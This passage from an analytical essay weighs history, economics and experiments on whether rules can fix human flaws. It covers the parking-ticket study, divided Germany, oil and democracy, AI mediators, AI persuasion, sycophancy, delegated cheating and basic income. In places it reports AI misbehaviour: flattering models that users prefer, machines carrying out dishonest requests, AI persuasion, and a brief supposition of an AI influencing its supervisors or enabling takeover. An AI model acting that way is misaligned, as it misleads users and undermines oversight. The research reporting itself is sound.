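A less demanding option, which would not require the whole world to stop and think, is to make early rules expire. MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep humanity's options open. A treaty on space could, for instance, allow research stations but no permanent claims for fifty years. The risk is that whoever benefits from the temporary rules uses the time to make them permanent, as in lock-in escape velocity. MacAskill also warns that even a minimal set of shared moral norms could become much more rigid.

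### What would make the regress stop

Flawed people would have to choose any of these arrangements, so the regress objection also applies to the long reflection. But flawed people can start a process that improves on their own designs, and whether it does depends on how much of each mistake remains after each revision. If each round of design keeps 80 percent of the previous round's flaws, about 11 percent of the original flaws remain after ten rounds, even if the first designers were poor. If each round instead increases the flaws by 10 percent, they are 2.6 times as large after ten rounds, and better initial designers would only have delayed the problem.

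Cotton-Barratt describes a similar process for AI, in which a system that already cared somewhat about being aligned, and was honest with itself, might notice its own faults and help correct them, so that each change improved it. He adds that it would be hard to be confident that a system had started close enough to the right goals for this to work. Human institutions face the same uncertainty, because a court or parliament may be sure it is improving when it is only moving further towards what it already prefers.

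The regress would stop only if people no better than today's adopted rules that made their successors' choices better than their own. Those rules would have to let someone outside the ruling group discover a mistake and force a correction, and prohibit irreversible choices until several rounds of correction had taken place. The people with the power to adopt such rules have the most reason to agree to them early, while no company or country can be sure it will be in control.

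## What history shows about people, institutions and technology

Flawed people sometimes adopt rules that make them, or their children, behave better than they otherwise would. History gives some idea of how often that works, but several things usually change at once. A corrupt country usually has both dishonest officials and weak courts, so comparing it with a country that has little corruption can't show which matters more. The most useful studies compare people with different habits under the same rules, or similar people under different rules.

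### Diplomats and parking tickets

Until late 2002, United Nations diplomats could ignore New York parking tickets because diplomatic immunity protected them from any penalty. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used the city's records to compare officials from 149 countries, most of whom worked within a mile of the UN. In about five years, these officials left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, with fines totalling over $18 million. The most common offence was stopping in a loading zone, which typically meant blocking a driveway or business entrance.

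Kuwait's mission had 249 unpaid parking tickets per diplomat per year, Egypt's had 141 and Nigeria's had 59. The Norwegian, Swedish and Canadian missions had none. In the study's main statistical model, Norway's level of corruption, as rated by experts and investors, is associated with about 80 percent fewer violations than Nigeria's. The link held after Fisman and Miguel adjusted for national income. It also held for tickets issued late at night and well away from the UN, so a shortage of parking near work doesn't explain it.

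But corruption ratings were only weakly related to tickets per diplomat, with a raw correlation of 0.18. Kuwait had the worst record despite a better-than-average rating, and Colombia had no unpaid tickets despite a poor one.

In October 2002 the US State Department let New York City remove the diplomatic plates from any vehicle with three or more unpaid parking tickets. Violations fell by over 98 percent almost at once. The average country had 978 unpaid tickets in the five years before the change and 11 in the three years after it.

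Corruption in diplomats' home countries still predicted who broke the rules, in the same proportion as before. Suppose one mission had 100 unpaid tickets and a more honest one had 20. On the study's estimates, enforcement would cut these to about 1.2 and 0.24. The first mission would still have five times as many, but the gap would shrink from 80 tickets to about one. Illegal parking fell sharply, even though the diplomats' norms may not have improved at all.

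By the repair test, the limit was one of design, because a rule fixed nearly all of the problem without changing people's habits. This doesn't show that rules generally matter more than norms. The 98 percent is the effect of going from no penalty to a serious one, while the 80 percent is the difference between two particular countries, so the comparison depends on the units, as MacAskill's ratio of 36 did.

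New York also had an unusually easy job because any traffic officer can see an illegally parked car, the city wanted to punish the offenders, and the offenders had no vote on the rule. In a corrupt country, the officials who break a law are often the ones who would have to enforce it. Fisman and Miguel warn that in many poorer countries, changing the law may not change enforcement.

Good habits also seemed to weaken without rules to support them. Diplomats collected more unpaid tickets the longer they stayed in New York. The proportional rise was steepest among those from the least corrupt countries, although they started from a much lower level. The rise happened almost entirely before 2002. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because the difference between countries was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared diplomats only with their own earlier records. The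 researchers also couldn't test whether years of enforcement eventually made anyone more honest, which is the main question for anyone hoping to improve people through better rules.

### One country under two systems

Germany's division provides a longer test. East and West had similar average incomes before the Second World War, but when the communist state collapsed, output per person in the East was less than half the Western level. Korea's division produced an even larger gap. *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) puts income per person in 2000 at about $16,100 in the South and $1,000 in the North. Such figures are rough because a planned economy has no market prices with which to measure output, but the gaps are far too large to be explained by measurement error.

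Communism also seems to have changed what people wanted. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after allowing for their economic interests. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. The gap was shrinking fast enough to close in one to two generations.

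That forecast may have been too hopeful. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023) found that the gap remained 27 years after reunification and was closing more slowly than before. People born in the 1990s, who had never lived under communism, were more likely to want the state to support families and the elderly if they had an East German parent.

The gap between East and West Germans was also larger than the gap between West Germans and Turkish immigrants living in the West. *How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?* found this for all five questions in a 1997 survey that asked whether the state should look after families and people who are unemployed, sick, old or in need of care.

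*The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that the Allies drew the border along the boundaries of old states and provinces, and that the people on either side already differed. The discussion above was therefore wrong to treat Germany as though similar people had been assigned to two systems at random.

| Before the Second World War | Future West | Future East |
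|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar share of workers, 1925 | 35.6% | 47.4% |
| Communist vote, December 1924 | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Vote for all left-wing parties, December 1924 | 25.4% | 40.6% |
| Women in paid work outside domestic service, 1925 | 32.5% | 38.5% |
| Attendances at Communion per 100 Protestants, 1900–1910 | 55.4 | 39.1 |

East and West Germany also started under unequal conditions. The Soviet Union took far more from its zone in reparations and dismantled factories than the Western Allies took from theirs, and by 1948 the East's industrial capital had fallen to 69 percent of its 1936 level. About a fifth of the East's population then left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Those who left were better educated than the West Germans they joined and more likely to be self-employed, and they probably liked communism less than those who stayed. Some of the difference researchers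 found in 1990 was therefore much older than communism, and some came from this migration.

Becker and colleagues still conclude that communism had an effect. Attitudes to the state in East and West moved closer together after it ended, which pre-war differences alone would not explain. They also cite a study by Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella that avoids the problem of pre-war differences by comparing East Germans with one another. Children born just before or just after the cut-off date for starting school spent different lengths of time in communist classrooms, and each extra year made them less likely to get a college degree.

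After Germany reunified in 1990, life expectancy in the East quickly caught up with the West, but economic activity surged and then stalled despite huge transfers of money. Trust between strangers stayed lower in the East. The evidence on trust in institutions conflicts. One study that Becker and colleagues cite found that it had converged, while *How to explain the German East–West divide* reports that it is still lower in the East and links this to a feeling among East Germans that the country has treated them unfairly. If that is right, the lower trust comes partly from how reunification went, and not only from the forty years before it.

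Better institutions can therefore change people's values, but only slowly. If MacAskill is right that much of the long-run future could be settled within this century, people whose attitudes formed under older institutions will make many of the decisive choices. A rule adopted now would have to work even if those attitudes don't change.

### Habits that outlast their causes

Other economists claim to have found lasting effects of institutions that disappeared a century or more ago. In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011), Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon combined shipping records with a 2005 survey of more than 20,000 people in 17 African countries. People whose ethnic groups had lost the most members to the slave trade trusted their neighbours, their relatives and their local councils less. During the trade, people sometimes kidnapped and sold others they knew,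 so suspicion may have been a sensible habit that parents taught their children.

Nunn and Wantchekon also tried to separate the slave trade's effect on norms from its effect on institutions. Many Africans no longer live where their ancestors did, so the two effects can be told apart. Damage to local institutions should make trust depend on the history of the place where someone lives now, while damage to norms should make it depend on the history of the person's ethnic group. Both mattered, and the ethnic group's history mattered roughly twice as much.

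Studies like this have a statistical weakness. Nearby places tend to be alike in many ways, so a hundred neighbouring districts may provide much less information than a hundred separate experiments. Suppose the districts form ten clusters of ten identical districts. A researcher who treats all hundred as independent will make the margin of error too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. A result that looks four standard errors from zero, and so almost certain, is then only about 1.3 away and could easily be chance.

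In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Morgan Kelly examined 27 studies from leading journals that link modern outcomes to historical causes. He replaced the historical cause in each study with random numbers that varied smoothly across the map. In most of the studies, these numbers often explained the modern outcome better than the real history did. In a later paper, *Understanding Persistence* (2020), he found that simple controls for geography typically cut the estimated effects by more than half and left most of the well-known results statistically insignificant.

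Such controls can remove real effects as well as false ones. Slave raiding was heavier in some regions than in others, so a researcher who removes all the broad regional patterns will also remove some of its consequences. This matters for the size of the effects, but it doesn't justify the overly narrow margins of error.

A better reply is to compare people who live close together. In *The Empire Is Dead, Long Live the Empire!* (2016), Becker, Boeckh and colleagues studied five countries, including Poland and Romania, that the Habsburg Empire's border once divided. Nearly ninety years after the empire fell, people on the former Habsburg side trusted the courts and police more, and paid them fewer bribes, than their compatriots on the other side. Both groups lived under the same national laws, so something about the old administration had outlasted it. But neighbouring places may also differ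 for other reasons, as the German border shows.

Good institutions don't always produce lasting good habits. Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, studied descendants of the Kuba Kingdom in central Africa, which had courts, a police force and taxes from the seventeenth century. In experiments with money, these descendants cheated more than people whose ancestors had lived just outside the kingdom. The researchers suggest that parents put less effort into teaching honesty when the state already enforces it. This is a concern for any plan to have AI enforce good behaviour, since better enforcement might give people less reason to stay honest without it.

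The Habsburg and Kuba results point in opposite directions, and given Kelly's criticism, both the sign and the size of such effects are uncertain. There is much stronger support for the claim that norms can outlast the rules that produced them, partly because the German evidence doesn't depend on comparing distant places over centuries.

### Whether oil income weakens democracy

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) is the best-known evidence for a political version of the resource curse, from which the intelligence curse takes its name. It covered 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, including outside the Middle East. Ross proposed that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support, and pay for police and soldiers, and that it enriches a country without creating the educated, specialised workforce that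 tends to demand a say in government.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the claim that natural resources make countries more authoritarian in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). A country can depend on oil because it has a lot of oil or because it has little else. If two countries each export $10 billion of oil, and one also exports $90 billion of other goods, oil makes up 10 percent of that country's exports and 100 percent of the other's. Bad government may have kept the second country's other industries from growing, in which case it caused the dependence on oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with its own past, using data from as far back as 1800. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and in some tests they became more democratic.

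Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that both findings could be right, but about different periods. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poor countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and took the profit. Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data and found little sign of a curse before the 1970s and a clear one from about 1980.

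Their explanation is plausible, and it suggests that who receives the income matters more than the resource itself. Existing institutions matter too. *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006) compared 87 countries and found that resource wealth went with slower growth only where institutions were weak. The study measured growth, not democracy, but its finding fits Norway's experience.

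The oil evidence supports a narrower warning than Drago and Laine give. Most of it concerns dictatorships that lasted longer than they otherwise would have, and much less concerns established democracies that collapsed. Several of the countries that lead in AI are old democracies.

The Gulf monarchies also complicate the idea that people are treated well because someone needs their work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and have few political rights, while citizens pay little tax and hold comfortable public jobs. Workers whom employers can easily replace have little power, however useful their work is, but citizens may have family ties to the rulers or be able to cause them trouble. Drago and Laine could answer that the foreigners' situation shows what happens to replaceable workers, and that AI might make nearly everyone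 replaceable. But the citizens' situation shows that people can keep a claim on a state's wealth without producing much of it.

### Whether technology decides

Some writers think technology eventually determines a society's rules and values. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris argued that each way of getting energy favours the values that suit it. Foragers lived in small mobile bands and mostly valued equality. Farming societies needed people who would accept heavy labour and obey landlords and kings, and most came to regard hierarchy as natural. Fossil fuels raised the energy each person used from around 30,000 kilocalories a day in the richest farming societies to around 230,000 in the modern West. Industrial economies did better with educated, mobile workers who thought of one another as equals.

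In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine rely on Morris and also describe MacInnes and colleagues' model of competition between states. In that model, a new technology can make better societies possible and still leave people worse off if the most competitive society it allows treats them badly.

Jakub Growiec, an economist at SGH Warsaw School of Economics, takes a less rigid view in a January 2026 essay on what a good future with superintelligence might look like. He argues that technology limits which decisions people can make but doesn't determine which they choose. In 500 BCE the Persian Empire could rule some 17 to 35 million people, but democracy worked only in places like Athens, with at most 300,000. Modern technology allows a democracy of over 300 million people in the United States and one-party rule over 1.4 billion in China. Like Forethought, he leaves open whether the widening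 of moral concern over the last two centuries would last once AI did most skilled work.

Divided Germany is hard to reconcile with the strong version of this theory. Both halves had coal, steel and electricity, but East Germany was a dictatorship for forty years. China has also industrialised under one-party rule. A defender of Morris can say that East Germany's dictatorship eventually lost the competition, as the theory predicts, but a theory that allows exceptions for several generations gives little guidance about the next few decades, which might be long enough for a ruler to achieve lock-in.

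People also easily draw laws of history from short trends. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling. He then proposed a law of acceleration that covered human thought as well, and expected progress to become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

### Wages and votes in the industrial age

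Marx's forecast failed, but it was reasonable given the data he had. Robert Allen, in *Engels' Pause* (2009), estimated that output per worker in Britain rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent. When Marx and Engels published the *Communist Manifesto* in 1848, two generations of workers had seen little of the gain. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker then rose 90 percent and real wages 123 percent.

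Allen's explanation is that early factories needed more capital than Britain had. Profits rose, owners reinvested them, and once there was enough machinery, labour became the scarce input. This explanation depends on machines and workers being complements. In the worked example near the start, machine input rises to 100 while human input stays at 1. If markets paid each input what an extra unit of it adds to output, people would receive 99 percent of income with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but only 9 percent with an elasticity of 2.

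With an elasticity of 2, the human wage would still rise from 0.5 to 2.75 because total output grows so much. This is milder than the poverty Marx expected and closer to the outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people grow richer but control less of the economy.

Markets mattered, but workers also forced political change. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that English parishes with more threshing machines had more riots in 1830 to 1832, as farm labourers lost their winter work. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck showed that constituencies close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The next year, Parliament passed the Reform Act, which gave the vote to perhaps one man in five, mostly from the middle class. Farm labourers did not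 get the vote until 1884, after most of the rioters had died.

Reform had other motives besides fear. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that many existing voters supported extending the vote because they wanted politicians to stop handing out favours and start paying for public works such as drains and clean water, which crowded cities badly needed. In Germany, Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance for workers in 1883 partly to draw them away from the socialists, so even a government that voters could not remove sometimes had reason to help them.

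This record favours design on the repair test. Laws on voting, unions and insurance changed how workers lived even though factory owners did not become kinder, but the laws took most of a century.

### People who were still needed

In all these cases, someone still needed the people involved as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. East Germany built a wall because it was losing too many workers. A government that could rely on machines instead might have welcomed their departure.

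Armies offer a partial test of what happens when that need declines, because states that needed fewer soldiers still needed ordinary people as workers. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), by Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, covers 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. Railways made it possible to supply enormous armies, and precise long-range weapons later made those armies less useful. Western democracies did not take the vote away from men they no longer needed to conscript, but ordinary people did lose some of what they had gained. *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage's study of 20 countries, found that governments raised taxes on the rich mostly around wars of mass mobilisation and cut them in the decades after.

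The Scottish Highlands are a harsher example. In the early nineteenth century, landowners there found that sheep paid better than tenants, and evicted thousands of families. The tenants had no vote and no secure right to their land, and the courts sided with the owners. Small farmers gained the vote in 1884, elected their own members of parliament in 1885, and won legal protection from eviction in 1886. By then most of the clearances were over, and the families had gone to factories and colonies that still had work for them.

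## Experiments on people, rules and AI assistance

Experimenters can change one factor and hold the rest constant, which historians of the Highland clearances cannot do. They can put different people under identical rules, or give similar people different kinds of AI, and compare the results. But they have to work with volunteers, small stakes and short periods.

### One game in sixteen cities

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 university students in 16 cities play the same game for real money. In each round, four anonymous players each received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each player, including anyone who had put in nothing. Each contributed token therefore brought the group 1.6 tokens but left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off.

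If all four players contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80, or 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the project holds 60 tokens and pays each player 24. The contributors finish with 24, and the free rider, who also kept 20, finishes with 44.

In a second version of the game, players see what the others gave and can then spend tokens to punish them. Each token spent takes three from the punished player. If each contributor spends two tokens on the free rider, he loses 18 and finishes with 26, less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing. The contributors drop to 22, so they gain from punishing him only if he gives more later. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, which gave him time to change.

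But players can punish anyone they like. Someone who resents being punished can spend tokens in the next round to punish the people he suspects of doing it, who are usually the high contributors. Four tokens spent against a member of a fully cooperative group cut that member's earnings from 32 to 20, the same as if nobody had contributed. Herrmann and colleagues call punishment antisocial when the target contributed at least as much as the punisher.

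| City | Average contribution (of 20), no punishment | Average contribution (of 20), with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the statistical evidence was weak in some of them. It made no significant difference in the other five. Without punishment, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston, so a general unwillingness to share can't explain the gap between them when punishment was allowed. Across the cities, the more antisocial punishment students handed out, the less they contributed, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

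Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in countries where more people said in surveys that tax evasion, benefit fraud or fare dodging could be justified. These links could have other causes, since countries with a weak rule of law differ from others in many ways. The samples of a few dozen students also don't represent whole nations. But a different game produced a similar contrast. In *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, players could pay to harm a partner who had the chance to steal from them. American players very rarely harmed a partner who hadn't stolen, while Indian players did so about ten times as often.

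Herrmann and colleagues conclude that formal law and informal punishment complement each other, because people police one another well mainly where the courts also work. If so, a country that copies another country's successful rule may benefit from it much less than the original country did.

A different rule can sometimes avoid the problem. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran the game in southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is traditionally high, and found again that it damaged cooperation. They then changed the game so that the lowest contribution in the group determined everyone's result, which meant free riders could no longer benefit from others' higher contributions. Under this rule, the option to punish raised contributions substantially, and participants used it less.

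The ordinary game failed for a human reason, but people from the same culture did well under another rule, so under the repair test, this is a limit of design. That result may not carry over to real problems, because an experimenter can change how contributions combine by rewriting the instructions. Some real problems already work like the game with the second rule. A sea wall, for example, protects a town only up to the height of its lowest section. Cutting carbon emissions is different, because every tonne counts the same whoever saves it. Preventing an AI takeover may resemble the sea wall, since one careless developer could endanger everyone, although that developer might still profit from being careless in the meantime. The experiments therefore suggest that design can shift this human limit when the problem allows it.

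### AI as a mediator

AI might also change how people deal with one another. Existing tests of AI mediators mostly involve strangers typing about domestic politics, which is very different from the wars some hope such mediators could prevent. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built the Habermas Machine, named after the social theorist Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these rankings to simulate an election and shows the group the winning statement. Members then criticise it in private, and the system writes a revised version.

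The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and was offered a generous bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56 percent of the time.

In other groups, Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the share of members on each side of a question. Agreement rose by about eight percentage points after mediation. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority side raises the score by 40 points, so the average effect was equivalent to one person switching in every fifth group. When participants only read one another's opinions, agreement did not change.

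The procedure may deserve more of the credit than the AI. Views converged to a similar degree in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that consulting people privately and then offering them a joint statement works whoever writes it. The human mediators were also amateurs. Tessler and colleagues stress that the machine could serve many more groups, since it writes in seconds what took a person several minutes. Task-specific training also mattered, since their small model seemed to do better with it than a larger and newer model that had only received instructions.

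Tessler and colleagues also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, while views on Brexit didn't change. Different groups shifted in the same direction on several questions, which looks a little like moral convergence. But the machine doesn't check facts, and it isn't known whether the new opinions were better than the old ones or would have lasted a month.

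In a letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants' trust in the machine may come from misunderstanding how its makers' choices, such as the ranking method, shaped the results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a deeper objection from Volpe, that a system built to maximise consensus may work against the free exchange it is supposed to support.

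A later trial, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to worry. In groups of three, 879 people decide how to divide real donations among charities, with AI facilitators joining their five-minute text chats. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement compared with having none, but participants preferred having them. Participants said the facilitators made the discussion more inclusive, although participation was no more equal. The facilitators also shifted the money going to particular charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions. The analysis of these shifts was exploratory, and 5.5 points was the largest, so it probably overstates the typical effect. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) reports that recent studies have repeatedly found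 the same gap between participants' impressions and measured results.

Human chairs also steer meetings, but in different directions. Suppose 100 chairs each shift a decision by 5.5 points in a random direction. Most of these shifts cancel out, so the average shift across the 100 meetings is typically about half a point. If copies of one AI model run all 100 meetings and have the same bias, the average shift could be the full 5.5 points.

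AI may help more when people use it to prepare for a discussion and then talk without it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities before they debated a policy in groups of three. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, without AI, and the rest watched an irrelevant video. The chatbot groups scored higher on discussion quality, by 0.31 standard deviations over the video groups and 0.27 over the writing groups. If scores follow a bell curve, a chatbot group would have a better discussion than a video group about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference between them.

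The language model that ran the chatbot also scored the discussions. It might have given higher scores to people who had picked up its habits of expression, although Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model and against human readers. The effect came mainly from groups whose members disagreed at the start, where help is most useful.

These trials suggest that design can ease a human limit, since similar people argued better or agreed more when the procedure changed. But the gains were modest, and a facilitator that people liked could steer them without making them agree more.

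### Persuasion

The same fluency can be used to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

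Some of the human opponents had come through a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Opinion shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
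|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In another experiment, the unrestricted AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

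This is a limit of design by the repair test, because a cap on length and speed removed the advantage without making anyone harder to fool. The cap would have to bind every campaign, since one that obeyed it would lose to one that ignored it. Politicians with ordinary motives do sometimes accept limits on how they may persuade. Britain, for example, has long banned paid political advertising on television and radio, though private text conversations would be much harder to police.

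These figures don't show how far AI would move an election. Each participant heard from only one side, whereas in an election rival parties could all use AI and partly offset one another's influence. The danger is greatest if one side has a much better system, or if the AI has its own goals and tries to influence the people who supervise it. The AI in the experiment also argued for whatever position it was given, so the people it persuaded did not necessarily end up closer to the truth.

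### Flattery and dishonest instructions

An AI can also harm people's judgement by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people who received flattering advice about a conflict became less willing to repair it. The flattering model's answers referred to the other person and their possible point of view less often than a more balanced model's did. Participants still rated the flattering model's answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

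A less flattering model would fix the problem without any change in the users, so the limit seems to be design. But users' preferences give companies a reason to sell the worse model, which supports the earlier suspicion that flattery is profitable. The experiments measured what people said they intended to do, and some who felt vindicated may have apologised anyway after calming down.

People can also use AI to distance themselves from their own wrongdoing. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. Participants got the machines to cheat more when they could do so without asking explicitly, either by choosing the examples the machine learned from or by setting it a general goal. For example, a taxpayer who would never write "leave out my rental income" might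 be comfortable writing "get me the biggest refund you can". The pattern held whether people chose to delegate or had to.

When participants gave written instructions instead, they did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to, but machines were far more likely than people to carry out a fully dishonest request. The same problem could arise on a larger scale if machines replaced soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse bad orders. Explicit prohibitions for the particular task reduced the machines' compliance with dishonest requests but usually did not eliminate it.

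The temptation to cheat is human, but design can increase or reduce how much people cheat. People were more dishonest when the interface let them stay vague about what they wanted, and less dishonest when they had to state it and the model sometimes refused. An employer who wants the cheating done would presumably choose the interface that lets people stay vague.

### Three years of guaranteed income

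If AI does most of the work, people may live on payments they haven't earned. A large American trial of such payments came about because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought that people who lose their work to AI might need a basic income, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) describe the trial, which followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. A random 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average recipient's household income by about 40 percent.

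Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. The share of recipients in work was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their own income, excluding the payments, fell by about $1,800 a year, or 16 cents for each extra dollar they received.

Recipients spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients did not find better jobs or earn significantly more degrees, and although they became more interested in starting a business, they were not significantly more likely to start one. Rest is a reasonable use of the money for someone who is tired, but these results don't support the hope that free time alone will produce a more thoughtful society.

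Smaller trials found a different effect on employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, covers 30 randomised American pilots, which raised the share of people employed by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Only four of them paid 500 or more people, and small pilots give noisy estimates, so the large trial probably deserves more weight than this average.

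Recipients reported greater well-being than the comparison group in the first year, but the difference then disappeared. This fits the idea that people get used to comfort, which would be a human limit. Another explanation is that recipients spent nearly all the money as it came in and knew it would stop. A permanent income might have a more lasting effect, in which case the limit would lie in the programme's design.

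The trial provides little evidence on Bostrom's question about the loss of purpose, because most recipients who had jobs kept them, as did most of the people around them. Recipients' well-being did not fall below that of the comparison group, but they worked only an hour or so less each week, so this result doesn't show how people would fare without work. No experiment has studied a whole town whose work is no longer needed.

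### From an afternoon to a century

A guaranteed income made people happier during the first twelve months of Vivalt and colleagues' experiment, but the effect later faded. Theirs was by far the longest of these experiments. A session with the Habermas Machine took about an hour, the whole reflection experiment about 30 minutes, and a conversation with the persuasive AI less than that. The effects of these shorter experiments could also fade, or they could build up. For instance, people who consult a flattering AI every day might slowly lose the habit of considering anyone else's side.

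Running the experiments for longer would not close the gap, because in all of them the researchers set and enforced the rules. A student in Athens could waste another player's tokens but could not rewrite the game, bribe the experimenter or start a rival game with better terms for himself. Powerful people can do the equivalent of all three. The experiments measure what a rule or an AI system does once it is in place, but they don't test whether the people in charge would adopt it.

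The volunteers had also grown up under other rules and returned to them after the experiment. The long-run question is partly about people who have never lived any other way, such as children whose first adviser is an AI, or citizens whose grandparents were the last to earn a wage. An experiment on such people would take at least a generation, and if MacAskill is right about how soon the future might become fixed, the results could come too late to use.

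## What records of AI in use show

Records of ordinary use show what people do with AI when they, rather than a researcher, decide what to use it for and when to stop. But heavy and light users usually differ in other ways too, which makes causes harder to establish than in an experiment.

### What people hand over to a chatbot

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

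Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife, though on reflection she wouldn't. Or she might know what the forest is and care about it, but submit a public comment written by the chatbot that misstates her position.

Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, since a sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars can still go where she wants with satellite navigation. Deferring to an expert counts only if it leads the person to false beliefs or to choices that conflict with their values.

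A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A doctor also has the potential to disempower her patients, because she controls the treatment and explains the illness, but a good doctor doesn't do so.

To protect privacy, the researchers used AI models for most of the reading. A small Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also checked for signs that the harm had already happened, such as a user regretting a message the chatbot had written.

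| What the chatbot may distort | Example of a severe case | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only its ethical guidance | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
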